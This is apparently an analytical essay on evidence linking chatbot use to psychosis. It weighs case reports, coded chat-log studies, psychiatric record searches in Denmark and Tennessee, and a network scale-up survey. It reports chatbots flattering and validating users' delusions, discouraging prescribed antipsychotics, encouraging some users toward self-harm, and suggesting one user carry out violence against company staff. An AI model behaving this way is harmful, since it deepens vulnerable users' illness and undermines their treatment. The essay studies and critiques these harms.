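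Even when symptoms return after exposure restarts, the cause can be unclear. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient who became depressed on a higher dose of a diabetes drug, improved after stopping it, and became depressed again after restarting it. The doctors still call this supportive evidence, not confirmation. The patient had stopped for only two weeks, so about a quarter of the earlier drug level would still have been in the body. Delusions can also linger after someone stops using a chatbot, and how quickly they fade is unknown.

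### Ms. A

Ms. A had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

After a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o, partly for everyday questions and partly to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She stayed up another night pressing the chatbot for information about him and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As her conviction grew, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're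 not stuck. You're at the edge of something." She was in hospital several hours later.

Pierre told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the idea of communicating with her brother "only arose during the night of immersive chatbot use". If so, she did not come to ChatGPT with a fully formed delusion. The published case is a little less clear, because she was already looking for something she felt she was "supposed to find", and a chat log records only when she typed a thought, which she may have had earlier. Her loss of sleep certainly began before she used the chatbot.

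Her symptoms went away and came back, but a lot else changed at the same times, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it first appears.

| | Before the first episode | In hospital | Before the second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 36-hour deficit, then a sleepless night | Clonazepam at bedtime as needed | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Withheld | Taking it again |
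| Antidepressant | Taking it | Tapered | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Three in turn, ending with cariprazine | Stopped |
| ChatGPT | Long session with GPT-4o | Apparently none | Long conversations, latterly with GPT-5 |
| Delusions | Began | Resolved | Returned |

Any of the first five rows, alone or together, could explain the last one. *Characterizing the spiral* accurately summarizes the case as a relapse after Ms. A went back to the chatbot and stopped antipsychotics, but the summary omits that she had also restarted a stimulant and lost sleep. To isolate the chatbot's effect, her doctors would have had to keep her medicines and sleep steady while she used ChatGPT in some weeks and not others, and no ethics committee would allow that in someone who had just been psychotic.

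The second episode gives some support to the view that the chatbot was incidental. By then ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say the delusions returned largely without its encouragement. So she could become psychotic again without a flattering chatbot, though she may have needed the encouragement the first time.

Pierre and colleagues list the woman's mood disorder, stimulant, lost sleep and self-described magical thinking as possible contributors, and they diagnose either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis. They also conclude from the logs that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in how the first delusions formed. The logs are good evidence for that claim, but we can't tell from them whether a woman with two nights of lost sleep and a stimulant prescription would have ended up in hospital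 that week anyway, perhaps with a different delusion. Karthik Sarma, another of the psychiatrists, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

### Drugs, a fever and skipped doses

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, also had a long transcript, but they assigned the chatbot a smaller role in the illness. Their patient, a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history, became manic after taking about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept roughly five hours in six nights and talked intensively to ChatGPT for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". The chatbot told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked whether he had created a parallel universe,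 it replied that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness right now".

The chatbot also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. He agreed to take it after doctors detained him under mental health law. Shah and Morrin call any contribution of the chatbot to the illness "speculative" and think the drugs were a more likely cause. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", and he recovered, but he also caught up on sleep, took olanzapine for a while and had psychological treatment, so his recovery is poor evidence that the ban helped. *Machine Madness* (2025) describes another patient who had AI-related psychosis together with psychosis caused by a substance.

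*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a low fever and a fast heartbeat, and she heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Tests found no physical disease, though Aquilina thinks the girl probably had a virus. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and mood disorders ran in her family. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers.

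The girl's mania cleared over three weeks of treatment at home. About two months after she first fell ill, she became depressed, and her diagnosis changed to bipolar disorder. A shorter follow-up would have missed the depression, and the case might have looked much more like a single breakdown brought on by a chatbot. Aquilina describes unregulated access to such tools as a risk that, combined with other risk factors, could trigger or prolong serious illness.

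Sleep loss is particularly hard to interpret here. The girl later said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot. Hammad and colleagues warn against treating a step in a causal chain as a rival explanation. If a drug raises blood pressure and the high pressure leads to a heart attack, the drug still helped cause the heart attack. In the same way, if the chatbot kept the girl awake and the lack of sleep set off her mania, her insomnia was part of the chatbot's effect. But her insomnia may also have been the first symptom of her mania. Ms. A's on-call shift had nothing to do with ChatGPT, so the sleep she lost then is a rival explanation.

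*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already psychotic when his chatbot use escalated. He believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission. A clinic had diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone. Six weeks later he had improved little and was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. With his agreement, his clinicians switched him to long-acting injections and helped him cut down on the chatbot. His delusions weakened over about three months.

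Palaniyappan and Krishnadas think the skipped doses, which the chatbot had encouraged, probably contributed to the failure of his treatment, though they allow that he may have had other reasons for skipping them. They don't suggest that Noah made him psychotic, so any harm was extra months of illness, not an extra first episode.

### What the chat logs contain

Case reports quote the messages that clinicians found striking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) instead labelled all 391,562 messages in 19 people's logs, which covered 4,761 conversations. Using logs avoids a weakness of the 185 accounts from the Human Line Project, which relied on people's memories of the chatbot's replies.

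The participants were self-selected, as in those accounts, and some came from the same support group. Others answered an advertisement for people whom chatbots might have harmed, or came through journalists. Some had already appeared in well-known news stories, so the logs are not wholly independent evidence. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so all 19 users showed delusions because of how they were selected. Only four people gave any demographic details, and the study had no official diagnoses or medical outcomes, though one participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The study therefore provides very little evidence about who is vulnerable.

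After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored how well each code fitted each message from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

To check Gemini's labels, the researchers rated 560 examples themselves, and the labels matched the human majority 78% of the time. But Gemini had already flagged half of those examples. The researchers drew the other 280 at random. Gemini's labels marked the feature as present in 49 of these and the human majority in 25, with only 19 in common. The study's percentages may therefore be nearly double what they should be on average, although this check was small and accuracy varied a lot between codes. Two researchers also read every message flagged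 for suicidal thoughts, keeping 69 of 81, and every message flagged for violent thoughts, keeping 82 of 133.

Subject to that caution, Gemini labeled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. It labeled 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as claiming that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance, and 21.2% as presenting the chatbot as sentient. The paper gives the share of sycophantic chatbot messages as over 70% in one place and over 80% in another. Both figures include plain summaries of what the user has just said, which alone made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages.

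The chatbots' replies to people in crisis are more worrying, and these findings depend less on the automatic labels. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. For violent thoughts, the paper gives two conflicting rates of encouragement, 17% and 33.3%, so the chatbots encouraged violence in response to between about 14 and 27 of the 82 messages. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

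Moore and colleagues also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. They note that such talk could either promote heavy use or result from it.

A few participants also supplied a large share of the messages. One supplied 31% of the total and two supplied 48%, while the five who shared only a single conversation together supplied less than 1%. Percentages of messages therefore mostly describe the heaviest users.

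The study's biggest gap is that it has no comparison group. Nobody applied the same 28 codes to the logs of people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. If chatbots also ascribed grand significance in 35% of their messages to novelists who worked with them all night and never became deluded, the 37.5% found here would be useless as a warning sign. If the novelists' figure were 2%, the 37.5% would be a very good warning sign. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe these 19 people and can't distinguish delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

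### Who was influencing whom

In April, several of the same researchers used these logs to compare two explanations for the delusional exchanges (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *The Dynamics of Delusion*). In the first, the user supplies the delusion and the chatbot repeats it without affecting what the user says next. In the second, the chatbot's reply makes the user's next delusional message more likely, so each side reinforces the other.

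They reduced each message to a yes or a no: does it endorse a delusion? Their model then predicts the answer for each message from the answers before it. For a user's message,

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = *a* + *b*₁ × *z*(chatbot) + *b*₂ × *z*(user).

Here *a* is the user's usual level, and each *z* is a running total of one side's earlier delusional messages, with each message losing a fixed proportion of its weight at every turn. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Together the equations have four influences, each with its own strength and half-life, the number of turns it takes to halve.

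When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the data much worse. The test statistic was 2,988, and anything above about 8 would have been significant at the usual 5% level. The table uses their average estimates to calculate how much one delusional message multiplies the odds of a later one, with no others in between.

| Influence | Half-life (turns) | Effect on the next message | Effect two messages later |
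|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.10 |
| User on own later messages | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.53 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.73 |

For an average participant, when neither side has recently sent a delusional message, the statistical model estimates about a 5% chance that the user's next message is delusional. That chance rises to about 8% right after a delusional reply from the chatbot. The chance of a delusional chatbot reply rises more, from about 7% to 21%, right after a delusional user message. The user therefore has a much larger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot has on the user, but the user's effect is almost gone two messages later.

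Over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest, averaging nearly three times any of the others. This makes sense because a chatbot generates each reply from the preceding conversation, including its own earlier mistakes. Mehta and colleagues suggest that safety tests should check whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

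This evidence bears a little on cause. If chatbots influence their users, delusional replies should help to predict what users say next, and they do. Mehta and colleagues point out that this pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a causal effect, and they warn against reading their results as causal evidence.

A user might write at one in the morning that it's funny how the same numbers keep turning up. This message is labelled "no" because he hasn't endorsed anything impossible. The chatbot replies that the numbers are a message meant for him ("yes"), and he agrees ("yes"). In the model, his agreement counts as an effect of the chatbot's reply, although he may have been close to believing this when he wrote the first message. Labelling errors can have the same effect. Human raters confirmed only about two-thirds of the user messages that the software had labelled delusional, and the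 software missed other delusional messages. When it misses a delusion in a user's message, the chatbot's reply may still reflect that delusion, and the reply will then seem to predict what the user already believed.

A mania that builds through the night could also push the user's and the chatbot's messages in the same direction. The model starts every conversation fresh, while a person who is convinced that he has invented time travel will probably still believe it the next morning.

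The simple echo therefore looks less likely, but the study hasn't ruled it out. Even a proven effect on the next message wouldn't explain the illness, because the labels record only what people typed, not how firmly they believed it or whether they could still work and sleep. All 19 participants had delusional conversations, so the study also has no healthier users for comparison to show what would have happened otherwise.

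### Why more cases will not give a rate

One well-documented case can show that a harm is possible, and the harm best supported by these four cases is interference with treatment. Shah and Morrin read the messages in which ChatGPT discouraged olanzapine, and their patient gave that advice as a reason for refusing the drug. People with mania often refuse medication, so he might have refused it anyway. The evidence on delusions is almost as direct, because Ms. A's logs show a chatbot encouraging a belief as it took hold. None of the four cases establishes that a chatbot caused psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

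The cases also suggest that clinicians should ask whether patients stay up at night talking to a chatbot, keep the conversations secret, use the chatbot as their main confidant, or get advice about medicines from it. Pierre and colleagues add "deification", which means treating the chatbot as a superhuman intelligence or a god. These questions are sensible even if none of the signs turns out to cause harm. Researchers would need to know how common a sign is among users who stay well before calling it a risk factor.

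Pierre and colleagues expect that, as more cases appear, it should become possible to estimate how common AI-associated psychosis is. That seems too optimistic if the cases keep appearing as case reports, because journals, like newspapers, favour novelty. Adding up cases across the literature also introduces errors. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists an expert commentary as "Case 21" and an integrative review as "Case 22", though neither is a patient.

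Even a complete list of patients would not give a rate, because, as *Characterizing the spiral* points out, nobody has counted the intensive users who come to no harm. It also would not show how many additional cases chatbot use caused, since some of the patients would have fallen ill anyway. A systematic search of hospital records at least starts from a known number of patients.

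## Health records in Denmark and Tennessee

Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus searched 10.7 million psychiatric service notes for mentions of chatbots. Staff wrote the notes, roughly 200 per patient, about the 53,974 people who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The region has about 1.4 million inhabitants. In Tennessee, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

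These people were in the records because they had sought psychiatric care, whether or not they had anything to report about a chatbot. The two studies therefore avoid much of the selection bias that distorts press tallies and case reports, but they still depend on what clinicians wrote down.

### The Danish search

The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each, which they got by asking ChatGPT for likely misspellings, such as "chatpot" and "ChatJPT". The search found 181 notes, about one in 59,000, from the records of 126 patients.

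Two of the researchers independently read the 181 notes and judged whether chatbot use might have contributed to each patient's symptoms, settling disagreements by discussion. They decided that it might have in 38 patients. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. The other 16 fell into seven smaller categories, including mania and obsessions. The researchers could not publish exact numbers below five or describe individual cases, because doing so might identify patients.

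They also found 32 patients who seemed to use a chatbot constructively, for example to understand their illness or feel less lonely, and 20 who had used one for practical tasks. At least 36 of the 126 patients fit none of these descriptions.

The test for harm was loose. It included patients whose delusions were merely about a chatbot, so a man who used ChatGPT and came to believe it was spying on him could be one of the 11, even if he would otherwise have suspected his phone. It also included patients who asked a chatbot about suicide methods, which they might otherwise have looked up with a search engine. Aarhus University's *New research*, a press statement, says that chatbots likely worsened some of the delusions, but that the study does not document a direct causal relationship.

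### The Vanderbilt search

Bergson and colleagues searched notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 for AI-related words. An earlier version of their paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, gives "ChatGPT" and "AI" as examples. Searching for "AI" can find patients whom the Danish search would miss, such as a man who told a nurse about his AI girlfriend. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and discarded incidental matches, which left 73 people. Two raters sorted these patients into three groups, with 86.1% agreement, and a third rater settled disagreements.

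| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode | Median age | Earlier psychiatric hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) | 27.5 | 16 (57%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) | 29 | 14 (82%) |
| Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) | 36.5 | 22 (79%) |

Twenty-eight patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, the same number as had psychosis that a chatbot seemed to worsen. This supports the view that AI can supply the content of a delusion, as radio and television did, even if the person never talks to a chatbot. However, some of these patients may have used chatbots without telling their clinicians.

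Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt examined the records after seeing more incoming patients with AI-related delusions. Vanderbilt therefore probably has more cases than the average hospital, or staff who are better at spotting them. The seven patients of the Vanderbilt psychologist quoted by Becker's Behavioral Health may be among the 28, so adding the two counts could count the same people twice.

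### Catalysts, amplifiers, coauthors and objects

The researchers also classified the part the chatbot played for the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened. They used four roles proposed by Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and the psychiatrist John Torous, which Nagata and colleagues also list.

| Role of the chatbot | Definition used at Vanderbilt | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
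| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story through repeated exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the focus of delusional beliefs | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), Torous gives examples of three roles a chatbot can play. It is the object of a delusion when a person who is developing schizophrenia decides that it has supernatural powers. That person would probably develop schizophrenia even without the chatbot. It is an amplifier when a patient who has been managing an illness well loses sleep and friends because of an all-night romance with it. His example of a coauthor is a chatbot that encouraged a young British man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen.

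The raters probably found no coauthors because they were reading clinical notes. A clinician might note that a patient's paranoia got worse after long talks with ChatGPT, which sounds like amplification. A rater would need the chat logs, which Moore and colleagues had, to see a story develop over hundreds of messages. The roles also overlap. ChatGPT could count as both an amplifier of Ms. A's magical thinking and a coauthor of the story about her brother.

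The catalyst count seems to bear most directly on excess harm, but it depends heavily on what "previously healthy" means. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of taking psychiatric medication. If the raters excluded all of them, at most three patients could have qualified, however many breakdowns chatbots had caused. Torous uses a different test, reserving "catalyst" for cases in which the person was unlikely to develop the illness without the chatbot. A healthy 20-year-old may have been about to become psychotic anyway, while a woman who has taken an antidepressant for years might never have become psychotic without the chatbot. The share of cases that chatbots caused could therefore be higher or lower than three in 28.

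The amplifier group is also varied. Torous describes amplification as affecting patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, but at least seven of the 18 patients in the group must have been in their first episode, because only 11 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were past theirs. The "existing symptoms" of these first-episode patients may have been only a few weeks old. If a patient's few odd ideas would have faded without the chatbot, but it turned them into a psychosis that needed treatment, then the chatbot caused an extra first episode, even though the raters called it amplification.

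Torous thinks chatbots are very rarely true catalysts of psychosis. He specializes in treating psychosis in Boston, and when he read the news reports he expected a wave of patients, which never came. He also says people are not arriving at hospital blaming AI for their illness. The lack of such complaints is weak evidence, because someone who believes a chatbot has revealed the truth to him is unlikely to think it made him ill.

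### Why first episodes stood out

The Vanderbilt groups differed most clearly in the share of patients having a first episode of psychosis. This was true of 17 of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, compared with 3 of the 17 with neutral use and 8 of the 28 with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable to chatbots.

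However, the fact that 17 of the 28 recorded cases were first-episode patients doesn't show that these patients were more vulnerable. That depends on what share of all Vanderbilt's patients with psychosis were in a first episode. If it was 30%, the odds of being a recorded case were 3.6 times as high for first-episode patients as for the others. If it was 60%, the odds were about the same.

Clinicians may also take fuller histories when a patient first presents with psychosis. They will usually ask the family what has changed and look for a trigger, whereas the notes on a tenth relapse may mention only missed tablets. If chatbots had harmed 100 first-episode patients and 100 long-standing ones, and clinicians had recorded the harm for 17% of the first group and 11% of the second, the records would contain the observed 17 and 11 cases, even though equal numbers had been harmed.

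If fuller histories were the whole explanation, first-episode patients might be expected to have more neutral mentions too, but they had few. However, neutral mentions probably reach the records differently. A clinician looking for the cause of a breakdown wouldn't ask about uses such as finding recipes. Patients mention these in passing, and someone who has attended a clinic for ten years has had many more chances to do so. The neutral group may therefore contain too many long-standing patients to be a fair comparison.

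First episodes are more common in young people, so age could explain part of the difference from the patients with delusions about AI, who were older by a median of nine years. Age explains little of the difference from the neutral group, whose median age was similar. The difference from the patients with delusions about AI is also fragile. Its *p*-value is 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. If the raters had judged just one of the 17 patients to be past a first episode, the *p*-value would have been about 0.06, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The *p*-value for the difference from the neutral group would still have been about 0.01.

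Early psychosis may also lead people to chatbots. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just starting find it confusing and are "hungry for answers". *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often type questions related to their delusions into search engines, and that chatbots can take over that role. This would be reverse causation, but the chatbot could still do harm. Unlike a search engine, which returns a page of links, it may tell a frightened user that the pattern he has noticed is real.

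Patients in a first episode can still have a psychiatric history. Because only 11 patients in the group were past their first episode, at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients had a history of psychiatric medication, and at least five had an earlier psychiatric hospital stay. Some of the medication may have been for the same episode. Even so, the group looks quite different from the healthy people with no psychiatric history in many news stories.

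Sex and age give few clues about vulnerability. In Denmark, men made up 61% of the 38 patients with possible harm and 48% of all patients, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance in such a small group. The 38 had a median age of 28, compared with 27 for all patients. At Vanderbilt, 68% of the patients whose psychosis had worsened were male, but psychosis is more common in men anyway.

### Before and after GPT-4o

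Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues say the timing coincides with the model's documented sycophancy, but that their study design cannot establish causation.

About 57% of the study period came after GPT-4o's release. If cases had arrived at a steady rate, about 16 of the 28 would have come after the release, and the chance of seeing 24 or more would have been only about one in 800. So the rate almost certainly rose. But chatbot use and clinicians' interest in it were growing throughout the period, so the rate would probably have risen even if GPT-4o had been harmless.

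The table shows what steady growth would produce, with no jump when GPT-4o came out.

| Growth in recorded cases | Expected after GPT-4o's release, out of 28 | Chance of 24 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0.1% |
| 50% a year | 20 | 8% |
| 100% a year | 23 | 39% |

Growth of 50% a year is quite plausible. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. A similar survey a year earlier, with slightly different wording, found 13.1%, which makes a rise of nearly 50% from wider use alone.

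Clinicians were also paying more attention. Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that by April 2026 three in four psychologists in the American Psychological Association's survey had heard patients talk about using AI. Mentions of chatbots in the Danish notes also increased over time, and Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. If use and awareness each grew by 40% a year, and recorded cases rose in proportion to each, cases would nearly double every year even if chatbots stayed equally harmful.

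The Vanderbilt records could support a better test. Wider use and greater awareness should increase neutral mentions too, so the 17 neutral patients can serve as a comparison. If 14 or 15 of them also entered the records after May 2024, there would be no reason to single out GPT-4o. If only nine or ten did, the case against it would be stronger, though clinicians' growing interest in harmful use could produce the same pattern. Bergson and colleagues report how many patients entered before and after that date only for those whose psychosis had worsened.

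It is also unclear how many of the 24 patients used GPT-4o. The records mention ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and a note written in June 2024 may describe conversations from the previous winter. May 2024 may also be the wrong dividing line, because the update that OpenAI acknowledged was sycophantic came in April 2025, almost a year after GPT-4o's release.

### What 0.070% and 0.013% measure

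Dividing the cases by the patients gives a proportion for each study:

Denmark: 38 / 53,974 = 0.070%

Vanderbilt: 28 / 215,712 = 0.013%

The Danish figure is about five times as high, mostly because it covers every kind of psychiatric harm. For delusions alone, it is 11 / 53,974, or 0.020%. With so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.010% to 0.036%, and includes the Vanderbilt figure. This agreement is less meaningful because the Danish researchers had about 200 notes per patient to search, while Bergson and colleagues had fewer than three records per patient.

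Both proportions count patients whose notes mentioned a problem at any point in roughly three years, regardless of how long each patient was at risk, so neither is an incidence. Some of the Danish patients may have had their only contact in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

The bigger difficulty is that clinicians in these hospitals didn't routinely ask about chatbots. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, did ask new patients at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Another 236 patients skipped the question, but even if none of them had done so, the share would be 23%. Only 0.23% of the Danish patients had notes that mentioned a chatbot, for any purpose.

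Part of that hundredfold gap is real. The German survey came later, when more people used chatbots, and its patients were seeking psychotherapy, so they may have been more willing than most to talk about their problems. But if only one in 20 of the Danish patients had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, that would be about 2,700 people. Even if all 126 patients in the search results were among them, the notes would omit this use for more than 95% of the group.

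Patients often don't tell anyone about this kind of use. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, reports that patients sometimes disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. A clinician who hears only that a patient likes ChatGPT may record it as a harmless habit, and a researcher reading that note would have no reason to count it as harm.

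The search terms also miss cases. The search would not find a Danish note about long nights talking to "kunstig intelligens" (artificial intelligence) unless the note also contained one of the listed words. Østergaard calls the 38 patients the "tip of the iceberg", and he is probably right that the notes miss many others.

Of the 126 Danish patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, 38 (30%) had possible harm. The share among all patients who use chatbots is almost certainly much lower, because clinicians write down what seems relevant to the illness. They are far more likely to record that a chatbot told a patient to stop his tablets than that one helped him write a letter. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply this 30% by the share of patients who use chatbots for their mental health, which was also 30% in Essen, and conclude that chatbots harm 9% of all psychiatric patients.

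Neither study compared chatbot users with similar patients who didn't use them, so the counts also include coincidences. If those 2,700 Danish patients did use chatbots, and 2% of psychiatric patients get clearly worse in any month, then 54 of the users would get worse every month even if chatbots had no effect. That is more than the 38 cases of possible harm found in almost three years, so all 38 could be coincidences. They could also be a small fraction of the real harm, and we can't tell which from the records.

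Bergson and colleagues also describe the denominator of the Vanderbilt figure inconsistently. In their results, 0.013% is the share of people receiving mental health care, which matches the arithmetic (28 of 215,712). In their discussion, it is "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis". Patients needed that diagnosis to be counted as cases, but not to be included in the denominator. The share among patients with psychosis, which a psychiatrist would probably want to know, must be higher. If 5% of the 215,712 had a psychotic disorder, it would be 28 in about 10,800, or 0.26%.

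Bergson and colleagues also say that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure different things. The Vanderbilt figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, and it includes only people whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen. OpenAI's user figure covers one week and includes anyone who shows the signs, whatever the cause. Its message figure counts messages rather than people, and one manic user can send hundreds in a night. The Danish proportion happens to match OpenAI's user figure almost exactly, and the Vanderbilt one is close to the message figure, so researchers could cite OpenAI's estimates in support of either result, even though the two differ fivefold.

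### Asking every patient

*Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* is a planned search of records at South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust. The applicant is Hamilton Morrin, also first author on the study of 185 volunteered accounts. The project will look at how often clinical records mention chatbots and which patients use them, and will review some records of people with psychosis for signs that chatbot use led to or worsened their symptoms. It would show whether the Danish and Vanderbilt patterns hold in a third hospital system, but it would also depend on what clinicians chose to write down.

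If clinicians routinely asked every new patient about chatbot use at intake, researchers would know how many did and didn't use chatbots, and the count of affected patients would no longer rise just because staff had read about "AI psychosis". The count would still jump in the year the questions began. For example, if a clinic sees 20 affected patients every year and the questions raise the number it notices from two to 15, cases would appear to have increased more than sevenfold.

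A yes-or-no question about chatbot use wouldn't help much, because most young patients will soon say yes. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* proposes a broader set of topics: AI use, Why, Attachment, Reality and risk, and Effect on functioning. For research, clinicians would also need to record hours of use, use at night, and the dates heavy use and the first symptoms began.

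They would also need to ask more than once. The 19-year-old described by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas was spending only a few hours on games and social media before his chatbot use escalated, so asking only at the first appointment might not have revealed the escalation. Sheffield recommends that psychiatrists regularly ask patients how they are using AI.

The most useful step would be to ask people without psychosis the same questions. Suppose a hospital asked 200 first-episode patients and 200 people of the same age and sex from its other clinics about a typical month in the previous year. If 30 of the patients and 10 of the others had talked to a chatbot for more than three hours a day, the odds of heavy use would be about 3.4 times as high among the patients. Early psychosis could still have caused the heavy use. To test that, the researchers would ask about the months before the first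 symptoms and, if the patients agreed, check their answers against the dates on their conversations. With thousands of such patients, they could also see whether the risk rose with hours of use among people who had no symptoms when they started.

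## A survey that asked people about their acquaintances

People who never see a clinician leave no hospital record, but their friends may still notice that something is wrong. In August 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. His post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* uses the 4,156 responses to estimate that about one person in 10,000 develops it each year, or one in 100,000 under a strict definition.

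If one person in 8,000 is affected, asking 4,156 readers only about themselves would turn up about half a case on average, too few for a useful estimate. Asking them about their friends, relatives and co-workers extends the survey to several hundred thousand people.

### How the method works

Researchers call this approach the network scale-up method. It began after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, when researchers wanted to estimate the death toll and one of them asked people around the city how many of the dead they had known (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2020, *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method*). Others have since used it to estimate how common drug use, homelessness and, according to *Using Social Networks to Estimate the Number of COVID-19 Cases*, suicide attempts are.

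The method treats each person's circle as a small copy of the population:

*m* / *c* = *e* / *t*

Here *m* is the number of people a respondent knows who have the condition, *c* is the number of people the respondent knows, *e* is the number of people in the population who have the condition, and *t* is the size of the population. Researchers add up *m* and *c* over all respondents. If the respondents know 100,000 people between them, and 5,000 of those people inject drugs, researchers estimate that 5% of the population injects drugs.

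Few people can say how many others they know, so researchers usually estimate *c* from groups of known size. If 1% of a country's people are called Anna and the average respondent knows three Annas, the average circle is about 300. Estimates can vary a lot between surveys. *Population Size Estimation of Men Who Have Sex with Men*, an online study in Japan, found an average circle of 363.5 people, whereas earlier Japanese studies had found about 200.

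The best-known error is that people may not know when an acquaintance is affected. Laga and colleagues cite a study in which HIV-positive people said that only 49% of their relatives knew about the infection. If researchers can estimate the share of acquaintances who know, they divide the number of apparent cases by that share. For example, if half know, 1,000 apparent cases become 2,000.

People with the condition may also have smaller circles, which gives fewer respondents a chance to report them. Feehan and Salganik (2014), in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, correct for both problems. Leaving out a further adjustment for people whom the survey could not have reached, their correction is

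corrected estimate = basic estimate / (*δ* × *τ*)

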